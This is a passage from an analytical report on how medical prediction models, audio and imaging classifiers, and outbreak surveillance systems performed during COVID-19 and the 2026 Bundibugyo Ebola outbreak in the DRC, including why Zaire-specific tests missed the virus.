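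Only 26% of the assessments included a calibration plot, so doctors usually could not tell whether the stated risks were accurate. Most papers reported only the C index, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Among the results at low risk of bias, the C index ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 where developers assessed their own new models and from 0.56 to 0.78 in the tests on other patients. The two ranges come from largely different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one model's C index fell on other patients.

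### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found even worse results for models that analyze chest X-rays and CT scans. Their review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, identified 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening and examined the 62 that also passed a quality screening. To pass, a deep-learning paper had to report essential details of how the developers had trained and tested the model. None of the 62 described a model of potential clinical use, even though these were the better-documented studies.

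Some faults were basic. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* explains that some developers used images of children as their examples of people without COVID-19, so the model could succeed by telling children from adults. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* describes "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other collections that already shared images. A developer using one could unknowingly test a model on images it had been trained on. Only about one in five models came with public code, which made such errors hard for outsiders to find.

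DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined in detail what such a model learns. They assembled their data in the way that was usual at the time. Their COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which others had collected from scientific papers and websites. The images without COVID-19 were about 112,000 X-rays from a single American hospital. Every difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore perfectly predicted the label. Similarly, one model in the table compiled by Wynants and colleagues scored 0.996 in a test where the people with COVID-19 were from China and the people without it were from the United States.

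The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained did very well on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then tested less troubling explanations for the drop. Simpler models also did worse on the Spanish X-rays. So did models tested only on patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 according to a radiologist, which ruled out the possibility that the Spanish patients were just harder to diagnose.

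Maps of the image regions that influenced the networks often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the laterality marker, a letter that technicians place on an X-ray to show left or right. The style of this letter differed between the sources. To test its effect, the researchers swapped markers between images. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and changed them more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

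The networks did learn some real signs of the disease. When the researchers trained another network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, it clouded both lungs, as the real illness does. But they concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of that performance had disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest could come from clues that carry over between hospitals, such as the patient's position or sex. They did not measure how much. If it is a substantial part, a bad model can still look acceptable when tested at a second hospital, the usual remedy.

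Drawing the X-rays with and without COVID-19 from the same region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, because the two groups still came from separate collections made at different times. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, suggests that careful curation may help. It found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It tested only for certain kinds of clue, so the three may contain others.

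Recent assessments of this work disagree. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, credits COVID-19 imaging models with sensitivity and specificity above 90% and describes them as reliable support for clinicians. Developers reported those figures, and DeGrave and colleagues showed how a model can score this high without recognizing the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names such shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of usable models and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. The lack of outside testing extends beyond imaging. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence for Infectious Disease Surveillance, Diagnosis, and Prognosis*, Chan (2025) reviewed 77 studies published between 2020 and April 2024 and found that most had not been validated in a different group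 of patients.

### Cough recordings and the effect of recruitment

Other developers tried to detect COVID-19 from sound. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) proposed screening people, including those without symptoms, from a forced cough recorded on a phone. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that audio classifiers showed promise, and 44 of them gave a score above 0.90.

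In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested audio-based screening for the British government with recordings from 67,842 people who had all taken a laboratory test. They fixed the analysis plan in advance. When they split the participants at random into training and test groups, as most earlier studies had, their best classifier scored 0.846.

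How people joined the study explains most of this. Many participants came from the national testing program, where almost everyone had taken a test because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of uninfected participants. Asking each person "do you have any symptoms?" would have scored 0.85, the same as the classifier. The question works less well in the general population, because many infected people feel fine. If 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, as the researchers assumed for illustration, the question's score falls to 0.73.

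A classifier that detects a hoarse voice or a cough can use this pattern without detecting anything specific to COVID-19. To remove the pattern, the researchers built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people matched on age, gender and symptoms. The score fell to 0.619 on this group.

Even this result may overstate how well the classifier could detect COVID-19 from sound. In an exploratory check with a simpler classifier, which scored 0.60 on the matched group, the researchers replaced each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed any sound specific to COVID-19 and lowered the score to 0.5. The classifier still scored 0.55, which suggests that part of its accuracy on the matched group came from something else that differed between infected and uninfected people, such as background noise or unreported symptoms.

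Testing on later data did not reveal the problem. The main classifier scored 0.818 on recordings made after the end of November 2021, because the later participants had joined in the same way. After matching, it scored 0.621.

Coppock and colleagues also asked whether sound would add anything to a symptom questionnaire. They selected test participants to resemble the general population and varied the share of uninfected people who had symptoms.

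| Uninfected people with symptoms | Sound only | Symptoms, age and gender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire beat the recordings in every comparison. Adding the recordings to the questionnaire improved the score by 0.02 to 0.03. But when the researchers converted accuracy into infections prevented, whether the questionnaire or the combination was better depended on how common the virus was and how costly it was to isolate someone.

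The harm done by isolating people can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 people are infected and officials isolate everyone with symptoms. At the rates in the illustration above, they isolate 13 of the 20 infected people and 196 of the others. If each infected person would otherwise have infected one more, isolation prevents 13 infections. The policy is worthwhile if isolating a person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, since the total harm is then equal to about 4 infections. At 0.2 infections per person isolated, the total is about 42, and the policy does more harm than good.

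### How loss of smell joined the symptom list

How well a symptom questionnaire works depends on which symptoms it includes, and in March 2020 the official lists left out loss of smell, one of the best clues to COVID-19. British advice mentioned fever and a new continuous cough. Ear, nose and throat specialists had begun to warn of patients losing their sense of smell, but nobody knew how common this was.

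On 24 March, researchers at King's College London and the company Zoe launched an app on which people recorded how they felt each day, including any loss of smell or taste. By 21 April, the app had about 2.6 million users in Britain and the United States, and 18,401 of them had reported a test result. On 11 May, Menni, Valdes and colleagues published their finding that 65% of those who tested positive had lost their sense of smell or taste, compared with 22% of those who tested negative.

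An American surveillance definition already included the symptom in early April. Britain added it to its official definition on 18 May, eight weeks after the app's launch, and WHO did the same on 7 August.

The 65% is not a reliable estimate for all infected people. Users chose to join, tests in those weeks went mainly to the very ill and to health workers, and news reports about loss of smell may have prompted people to mention it. But the difference between the groups was large, and the symptom is rare enough in other illnesses to be a useful sign of COVID-19. The data came from a simple question asked of a very large number of people, including many who were never admitted to hospital. A model trained only on hospital records would have had difficulty detecting this link, because few hospitals recorded the symptom before anyone suspected it mattered.

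### Models already in use when the disease arrived

Some hospitals were already running prediction models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, when their first COVID-19 patients arrived. This model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts, at most one per patient per day, before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems.

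| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so relatively healthy patients were missing from the wards, but this can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have left the number of alerts at 953 a day and raised the share of patients with an alert to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients than before.

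The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial infections, which are treated with antibiotics, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong action. The nurses noticed the increase in alerts, but a model that began to issue too few would have attracted less attention.

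Not all models failed. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They trained it on visits to Southampton General Hospital in England from before the pandemic. On later visits, it scored 0.856 before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 0.826 from then until the end of April. The drop was small, probably because age, existing illnesses and arrival by ambulance predict admission whatever the patient has.

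Precision, a common measure, is the share of predicted admissions that really happened. It rose during the pandemic, although the model had not improved. People with minor injuries were staying at home, so a larger share of those who came to the hospital needed a bed. At a setting that caught 75% of admissions, the model raised more false alarms among patients who were later sent home.

The researchers also tracked how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions, using SHAP values. These measure how much adding one fact about a patient changes a prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other facts. The researchers converted the values into shares of the total for each patient and averaged them by week. The share due to breathing rate peaked in December 2019, during the flu season, and again in March 2020, before the model's accuracy had clearly fallen. Duckworth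 and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such changes as an early warning of a new disease.

The records do not show that the method would have worked as a warning. By March 2020 the staff already knew about COVID-19 and were measuring breathing rate and oxygen more often because of it, so the signal may partly reflect their response. The flu season produced a similar peak, so the signal can indicate respiratory illness but not whether the illness is new. The researchers looked back at one hospital and set no alarm threshold, so the method's false alarm rate in an ordinary year is unknown.

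Their data also show that the new disease changed how staff recorded patients' complaints. The hospital's software at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered more patients under vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put details such as low oxygen or chest pain on breathing in a secondary field. A sudden increase in vague labels might be worth monitoring too. When the hospital added a COVID-19 category, the old model could only treat it as missing information.

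### What the better models needed

The best-known success is the 4C Mortality Score, which estimates the risk of death for patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19. It adds up points for eight items: age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen level, consciousness and two blood tests. Knight, Ho and colleagues developed it with data from 35,463 patients in 260 British hospitals and tested it on another 22,361 admitted later. In the test group, about 1% of patients with 3 points or fewer died, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more.

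Independent data mostly support the 4C score. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* tested eight models on 46,914 patients from 18 countries. The 4C score was one of the two most promising, with a C index of about 0.80, although its predicted risks needed adjusting before hospitals elsewhere could use them. In their last update, Wynants and colleagues do not list it among the models at low risk of bias, and they criticize the calibration plot in the paper by Knight and colleagues as hard to interpret. They do recommend a related tool, the 4C Deterioration model, for further testing. A score can therefore work well even if the paper describing it has flaws, so the 545 models rated at high risk of bias are not necessarily useless.

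Researchers developed the 4C score with data from about 86 times as many patients as the median model in the review. They could build it in 2020 only because they had written the study protocol years before the pandemic, so hospitals could start enrolling patients in early February. Even so, the data for developing and testing the score ran to the end of June, and the paper appeared in September, months after Britain's first wave had peaked in April.

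Few outbreaks of unknown cause will supply that much data. The median COVID-19 model had 74 patients with the outcome, and the reviewers judged most samples of about that size too small. A model of the Panzi outbreak would have had only 48 deaths, probably from several diseases.

Wynants and colleagues recommend adapting existing models, which takes less data than building new ones. NEWS2, a general warning score used in British hospitals, predates COVID-19 and is based on breathing rate, oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness. In the study of 411 patients that supplied the 22 sound tests, it was one of the two best predictors of who would deteriorate. Two of the seven new models at low risk of bias, the PRIEST score for emergency departments and a model by Carr and colleagues, extend it. Because low oxygen and rapid breathing are dangerous in many illnesses, a hospital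 could use NEWS2 to decide which patients to watch most closely before anyone knew the cause, although the score cannot identify a disease.

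## How surveillance systems performed before the 2026 Ebola outbreak was confirmed

A score such as NEWS2 can help only after patients have reached a hospital. Health agencies use event-based surveillance to find outbreaks sooner by searching news, social media, rumors and informal reports for signs of unusual illness. Routine surveillance counts cases of listed diseases as clinics and laboratories report them. *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news* cites an estimate that about 65% of first reports of infectious-disease events worldwide come from informal sources, including the press and the internet.

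In the spring of 2026, an outbreak of Ebola disease in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested both kinds of surveillance. The virus had probably been spreading for at least six weeks when a laboratory identified it in mid-May. WHO had received its first alert only ten days earlier, after about 50 people had died.

### How a news item becomes an alert

If a local radio station reports that several nurses at one hospital have died of a strange fever, an event-based system first has to collect the report, usually by searching a list of sources for keywords in many languages. WHO's system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio, as Etien Luc Koua of WHO's Africa office explains in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026).

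Software then filters out irrelevant items, such as an article about "gold fever", and groups items that repeat the same story. Next, a classifier labels what remains. The Animal Echo, a publication of the World Organisation for Animal Health, explains that AI modules can determine whether a document is relevant, identify its topic and extract facts such as the disease, place, symptoms and number of cases. Finally, a person verifies the report by contacting the clinic or the health ministry.

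The story about the nurses could be lost at any of these stages. The station may not put its broadcasts online. A search for disease names will not find "a strange fever", and a relevance filter trained on past outbreak news may give a low score to a report that doesn't name a disease. If the story gets through, the ministry may reply that the tests were negative. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can interpret such a story without a disease name, but only if the story has been published. According to The Animal Echo, researchers are still working on how to recognize weak signals and how to decide whether two reports describe the same event.

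According to the review *AI-driven epidemic intelligence*, HealthMap has monitored online news automatically since 2006, while ProMED is a reporting network with human moderators. The review also describes the failure of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from people's searches. Google Flu Trends came to overestimate flu badly, partly because news coverage changed what people searched for. Systems that count news stories have a similar weakness, because news sites can copy one frightening report hundreds of times.

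### The alerts of December 2019

The best-known success of these systems came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. HealthMap flagged a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 30 December 2019, and BlueDot, a Canadian company that sells outbreak alerts, warned its clients the next day. *AI-driven epidemic intelligence* credits BlueDot with detecting the outbreak before public health agencies issued warnings.

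Doctors and officials in Wuhan knew about the pneumonia patients before the international warnings went out. The city's health commission sent hospitals notices about the cluster on 30 December, and these soon leaked online. The software found and passed on what local people had noticed, which was useful to people outside the city. It could not determine what was causing the pneumonia, whether it spread from person to person or how many people had it. Chinese scientists identified a new coronavirus in samples from patients in early January.

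### Measured results and stated aims

Most published evaluations of newer systems measure how well they read reports. *EpiGIS pro*, for example, gives a success rate of 92.4% for a language model that extracts disease events from news articles. This figure does not measure how many outbreaks the system would find, because the test does not include outbreaks that had no news coverage.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has studied the same task since 2024. *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on posts from ProMED and on Disease Outbreak News, WHO's official outbreak notices. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) combined several models to turn WHO's notices into a linked database that updates daily. JRC's technical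 report *The Digital Health Perspectives* (July 2026) brings this work together and finds that a combination of models is more reliable than a single one, but the tools are still prototypes. Remaining problems include invented facts and slow adaptation to new knowledge, a particular drawback when the disease is new.

JRC's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026) reports from exploratory research that AI can help combine scattered information about outbreaks faster than people can by hand, but that people must oversee such tools before agencies use them in real surveillance. The tools would therefore save analysts' time, but they would not necessarily bring earlier warning, especially where the source is WHO's own notices. WHO's first notice about the 2026 Ebola outbreak, for instance, came after the laboratory had already confirmed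 the virus.

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to automate the whole process. A language model gathers official case counts, chooses among more than 30 forecasting models and issues a warning at one of four levels. On data from the Chinese and US disease control agencies, its forecasts outperformed those of the best competing systems by 9.68% and 14.04%.

Those results are for diseases that the agencies already count. When a disease has no case counts, EpiGuard makes no numerical forecast, and a language model sets the warning level by reading official information. An outbreak of unknown cause would begin in this mode, which the forecasting results do not cover. EpiGuard monitors eight official sources, mostly in rich countries, and the only one with worldwide coverage counts influenza. For diseases with long records, EpiGuard declares the highest warning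 level, "critical", whenever the latest count is in the top tenth of past counts, so even a disease that merely fluctuated would be critical in about five weeks of every year.

Koua says that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two, and that 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region now use EIOS. These figures come from an official describing the agency's own program. Even if detection has become faster, better laboratories or more experienced staff may have contributed, and measuring the effect of EIOS would require a comparison that separates these causes.

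In October 2026, WHO (2026) adopted a goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The word "appearance" makes this goal hard to measure. A person infected with the virus behind the 2026 Ebola outbreak has no symptoms for 2 to 21 days, so the 24 hours cannot sensibly start at the first infection. The European Union's disease control agency also plans to introduce Epi+, a multilingual event-based surveillance platform that nine countries will pilot in 2027 (ECDC, *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform*, 2026).

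### Four unexplained clusters

Bundibugyo virus, one of several species of ebolavirus, caused the 2026 outbreak. It had caused two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2012. A different species, Zaire ebolavirus, had caused most earlier Ebola outbreaks in the DRC.

In the two months before the outbreak was confirmed, BEACON (Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network), a monitoring program at Boston University, published reports of four other clusters in the region that looked like viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola. BEACON's reports are freely available. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes the four clusters.

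| Date in 2026 | Place | Illness | Test results made public or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo | One suspected Ebola case | None |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, Democratic Republic of the Congo | One death after vomiting blood; several others with similar symptoms | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 people ill, 5 deaths | Negative for five haemorrhagic-fever viruses, then for more than 200 pathogens |
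| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever viruses |

BEACON relies heavily on AI, according to *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026). Its language model, PandemIQ Llama, was developed with 5.7 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of text in 31 languages, covering 16 priority pathogens. Several AI agents work in sequence to extract the key facts, assess the source's credibility and the event's severity and urgency, and draft a report, which human editors then review and expand. Bhadelia and colleagues do not say which of the four clusters the software found by itself and which came to the editors in other ways. The four reports are therefore evidence that the combination of software and editors works, but they provide little evidence about the software alone.

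Nobody has publicly linked any of the four clusters to the Bundibugyo outbreak. Bhadelia and colleagues, who work for BEACON, say they are not claiming a link, but they ask for an investigation because no authority has published a diagnosis for any of the clusters.

The evidence for a link to the outbreak varies by cluster. Kasaï is far from the outbreak area. In Burundi, the broad testing makes Bundibugyo virus unlikely, and no new cases appeared after the first group. The Beni cluster is perhaps the most plausible candidate because it was in a province next to the outbreak's origin, but it consisted of a single suspected case with no published result. In South Sudan, the laboratory excluded "Ebola virus", which strictly means the Zaire species. Without knowing which test the laboratory used, outsiders cannot tell whether the result also excluded Bundibugyo.

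Four unexplained clusters in two months may also be normal. The study of outbreak news from 2020 to 2022 described earlier found a published diagnosis for only 11% of outbreaks outside high-income countries. At that rate, four randomly chosen clusters would all lack a published diagnosis about 63% of the time. Suspected haemorrhagic fevers probably get more laboratory attention than the average outbreak, so the true figure may be lower. But Bhadelia and colleagues picked the four after the Ebola outbreak had drawn attention to such reports. They acknowledge that the region often has undiagnosed clusters, and they do not compare the number with earlier years. An official who treated every such report as a hidden Ebola outbreak would have raised many false alarms, because such outbreaks are rare.

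None of the four clusters was in Ituri, the province where the outbreak was detected. If the clusters were unrelated to the outbreak, BEACON's reports warned only of a general weakness in diagnosis in the region.

### From the first deaths to confirmation

Accounts of the first case differ. In its first notice, WHO (2026) identifies the first known suspected case as a health worker who fell ill on 24 April with fever, bleeding and vomiting, and later died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri. Bhadelia and colleagues write that a nurse died in Bunia on 24 April. CARNET's *2026 Ebola epidemic*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, describes a man who fell ill on 24 April and died on 28 April. Anyone training a model on these records would have to choose which account to use.

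The virus was probably spreading well before that. Bhadelia and colleagues cite an analysis of virus genomes from patients, which indicates that it had been spreading for at least a month and a half. According to CARNET, the Red Cross believes that three of its workers caught the virus on 27 March while handling bodies in Mongbwalu, a busy gold-mining area in Ituri. They died between 5 and 16 May. The March date may be too early. Ebola's incubation period is at most 21 days, so the workers would have fallen ill by 17 April and survived for at least 18 days, which is long for a fatal case. The genomes still indicate an early start. Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, add that the genomes fit a new transfer of the virus from animals, so the outbreak was probably not a continuation of an earlier one.

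Accounts of the first samples also differ. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said health workers sent samples to Kinshasa after another person fell ill on 26 April, according to CFJC Today, a Canadian news site. CARNET describes a possible warning signal on 30 April, followed by a negative test in Bunia. Bhadelia and colleagues date the samples that tested negative to 5 May.

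On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu. The alert reported about 50 deaths, according to the Canadian news site paNOW. Four health workers at the general hospital had died within four days. Such a cluster strongly suggests a disease that spreads through blood and other body fluids, because staff who care for the sick are among the first to catch it.

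A laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples from Rwampara, a nearby health zone, with the standard Ebola Xpert test, and all were negative. Richard Kitenge, the health ministry's incident manager for Ebola, told reporters that local authorities then assumed the illness was not Ebola, according to paNOW. Malaria, influenza-like illnesses and viruses spread by insects were also circulating in the area, which gave the authorities other possible explanations.

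Samples went to the national institute for biomedical research in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometers away. A rapid response team investigated in depth in Mongbwalu and Rwampara on 13 May. The Kinshasa laboratory found an ebolavirus in 8 of the first 13 samples, and genetic sequencing identified the species as Bundibugyo. Most of WHO's notice dates the confirmation to 15 May, but one passage gives 14 May. By then, officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

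WHO's notice refers to a "four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and the laboratory result, but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are 19 days apart. The gap was longer than four weeks if counted from the probable start of transmission.

### What twenty negative tests ruled out

The Xpert test is an automated version of PCR, which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of genetic material so that a machine can detect it. The copying begins only if short pieces of DNA in the test match the virus in the sample. In the standard Ebola Xpert test, these pieces match Zaire ebolavirus. Bhadelia and colleagues confirm that the test does not detect Bundibugyo virus, so even a patient with high levels of that virus gets a negative result.

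The 20 negative results were evidence against Zaire ebolavirus, but people took them to show more than that. To illustrate, suppose that before the tests an official gives a 10% probability to Zaire ebolavirus, 2% to an ebolavirus that the test misses and 88% to all other causes. Suppose also that half of the sampled patients have the disease behind the outbreak, the rest have something else, and the test detects 90% of Zaire infections. In a Zaire outbreak, each sample then has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of being positive, so the chance that all 20 are negative is 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million. Under either of the other explanations, all 20 are certain to be negative, leaving aside false positives.

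Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the last column.

| Explanation | Before the tests | Chance of 20 negatives | After the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaire ebolavirus | 10% | 0.0006% | 0.00007% |
| An ebolavirus the test misses | 2% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Other causes | 88% | 100% | 97.8% |

The results nearly exclude Zaire but slightly raise the probability of the species the test misses, because part of the probability Zaire lost shifts to that species. Another official might treat "Ebola" as a single possibility with a probability of 12% and assume that the test can detect it. That official would multiply 12% by 6 in a million and conclude that the probability of Ebola is below one in a million. The correct probability, given the same starting beliefs, is about 25,000 times as high.

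Later evidence can hardly correct such an error. Suppose the starting figures left out the four dead health workers, and that such a cluster is 20 times as likely with an ebolavirus as with the other causes. The first official's odds for the missed species rise from 2:88 to 40:88, or a probability of 31%. The second official's estimate also rises about 20-fold, but only to about 1 in 57,000.

The 2% is a guess, but the argument does not depend on its exact value. Bundibugyo caused one of the country's 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks. An official who divided the 12% according to that record would give Bundibugyo 0.75% before the tests and about 0.8% after them. A higher share is defensible for Ituri because it borders Uganda and was, until 2015, part of the province where the 2012 outbreak occurred.

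It is also plausible that half of the patients were true cases, since 8 of 13 samples tested positive in Kinshasa, though it is unclear how many of those 13 were among the 20 tested in Bunia. If only a tenth of the patients had been true cases, there would have been a 15% chance of all 20 samples testing negative even in a Zaire outbreak, and the probability of Zaire would have fallen only to 1.7%.

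The calculation also treats the 20 samples as independent, which matters more because heat during transport could have spoiled all of them at once. If there was a 1% chance of that, the probability of Zaire after the tests would be about 0.1%, more than a thousand times the figure in the table. Testing more samples from the same box would not have helped much.

The Xpert test could detect only the Zaire species, but people took a negative result to rule out Ebola. A classifier limited to a fixed list of diseases can make the same kind of error, although Xpert is not an AI system and nobody has reported that an AI system misclassified these patients. The test's sensitivity for Zaire did not show how well it would detect another species, just as a classifier's accuracy on malaria and typhoid does not apply to a disease missing from its list. The name made the mistake easier, because "Ebola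 virus" in the strict sense means the Zaire species, while WHO uses "Ebola disease" for illness caused by any of the related viruses. An "Ebola negative" result can therefore be accurate for Ebola virus even when the patient has Ebola disease.

An AI system given these results might not have done better. If its input contained only "Ebola test: negative", a model trained on earlier outbreaks, most of them caused by the Zaire species, would have learned to treat this as strong evidence against Ebola. A record that named the test and the species it detects would have let both a model and a person avoid the mistake.

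### Uganda's faster confirmation

Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but with far less delay. A 59-year-old Congolese man entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May. On 15 May, a laboratory in the city found Bundibugyo virus in a sample the hospital had taken when he was admitted.

*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) measured Uganda's performance against the 7-1-7 target, which allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the responsible authority and 7 days to complete the early response. The earliest infected traveler crossed the border on 8 May. Detection took 6 days, as the health system first recorded the event on 14 May, when a community leader alerted the director general of health services. Notification followed the same day,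 and the early response was complete 2 days later. The paper cites a study of 41 health events in five countries, in which only 54% met the detection target and 49% met the response target.

Uganda was better than Ituri at noticing the disease, but by less than the contrast between them suggests. The patient spent three days in hospital before the alert, and according to the review, low clinical suspicion was a problem, especially in private facilities. Patients in this outbreak mostly had fever, vomiting or diarrhea, while health workers had learned to look for bleeding. Uganda also had informal advance notice of suspected cases in Ituri, so its doctors were looking for a disease that others had begun to suspect. The sample also did not have to cross a war zone. The review relied on the recollections of people involved in the response, who may have been inclined to present it favorably.

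Detection time also depends on the starting date. Kayiwa and colleagues count from the day the first infected person entered Uganda, which investigators could reconstruct from a few known travelers. If detection in Ituri were counted from the official first case on 24 April to CARNET's signal on 30 April, it would also have taken 6 days and met the target. But the virus had probably been spreading there since early April or before. A detection time of two days, or a goal of 24 hours, means little unless investigators have looked for earlier cases.

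In the review's account of how Uganda detected its first case, a community leader made a report to an official who could act on it, and a nearby laboratory had the right test. The account does not mention any online monitoring system.

### Finding signals, interpreting them and testing samples

Zabré (2026), in *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, argues that the main difficulty in Ituri was that nobody combined the available signals quickly enough to support a decision. In the ten days between the alert and the confirmation, there were reports of rising illness in Mongbwalu, deaths among health workers, deaths in the community and heavy travel across the Ugandan border. According to Zabré, existing systems, including EIOS and ProMED, captured many of these signals.

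Officials already had enough information to doubt the negative Xpert results. The deaths of health workers, the test's known limits and the earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks pointed to another ebolavirus. A person or program that combined these facts could have raised that possibility on the day of the results. A language model might do this well, since the test's limits and the history of Bundibugyo are both in the published literature.

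Zabré's evidence is weaker for the claim that the systems had captured the signals in time. The article does not give dates for what each system recorded, so readers cannot check whether any of them detected signals from Mongbwalu before 5 May. It also covers only the ten days after the alert, which were less than a quarter of the delay if the virus had been spreading for six weeks by 15 May. About 50 people had died before WHO heard anything, which suggests that finding the signals was also a serious problem. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a virologist at the institute in Kinshasa, told reporters, "Our surveillance system didn't work," according to paNOW. The last ten days still mattered a great deal, because most cases in an uncontrolled outbreak are usually recent.

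Zabré works for Africa CDC and uses the outbreak to introduce PREIS, a proposed framework for combining signals. Zabré acknowledges that PREIS cannot yet process social media and that nobody has validated it on real outbreaks, and does not claim that it would have sped up the response in Ituri.

Uganda confirmed the virus one day after the alert, even though Kayiwa and colleagues found that its parallel electronic systems did not work together and that data sharing with the Democratic Republic of the Congo was poor. Uganda's laboratory could test for Bundibugyo, unlike the one in Bunia. This also counts against the view that combining information was the main bottleneck.

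Lack of access to a suitable laboratory probably explains more of those ten days than any failure of analysis. According to paNOW, only Kinshasa and Goma could test for Bundibugyo in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the M23 rebel group controlled Goma. If Bunia had had a 90% sensitive test for Bundibugyo and half of the patients were infected, the chance of 20 negative results would again have been about 6 in a million. The first batch would almost certainly have revealed the virus, and nobody would have had to work out what a negative result failed to rule out. If Africa CDC is right that samples left for Kinshasa soon after 26 April, part of the delay occurred in transit or in the laboratory, where better interpretation in Ituri would not have helped.

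WHO reports that armed conflict restricted the movement of surveillance teams and hindered the safe transport of samples. More than 270,000 displaced people were living in the province, and people moved constantly through the mining areas. Conflict also reduces the information an event-based system can collect, because journalists and health workers do not report on villages they cannot reach.

Cuts in foreign aid may have contributed, but the evidence is thin. In 2025, the United States ended about 83% of the programs run by its aid agency, USAID. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) argues that this weakened outbreak detection networks in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where USAID had paid for community surveillance and sample transport. Mirugwe concedes that the account is circumstantial, because nobody has published data on which activities stopped in the affected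 zones or compared detection there before and after the cuts.

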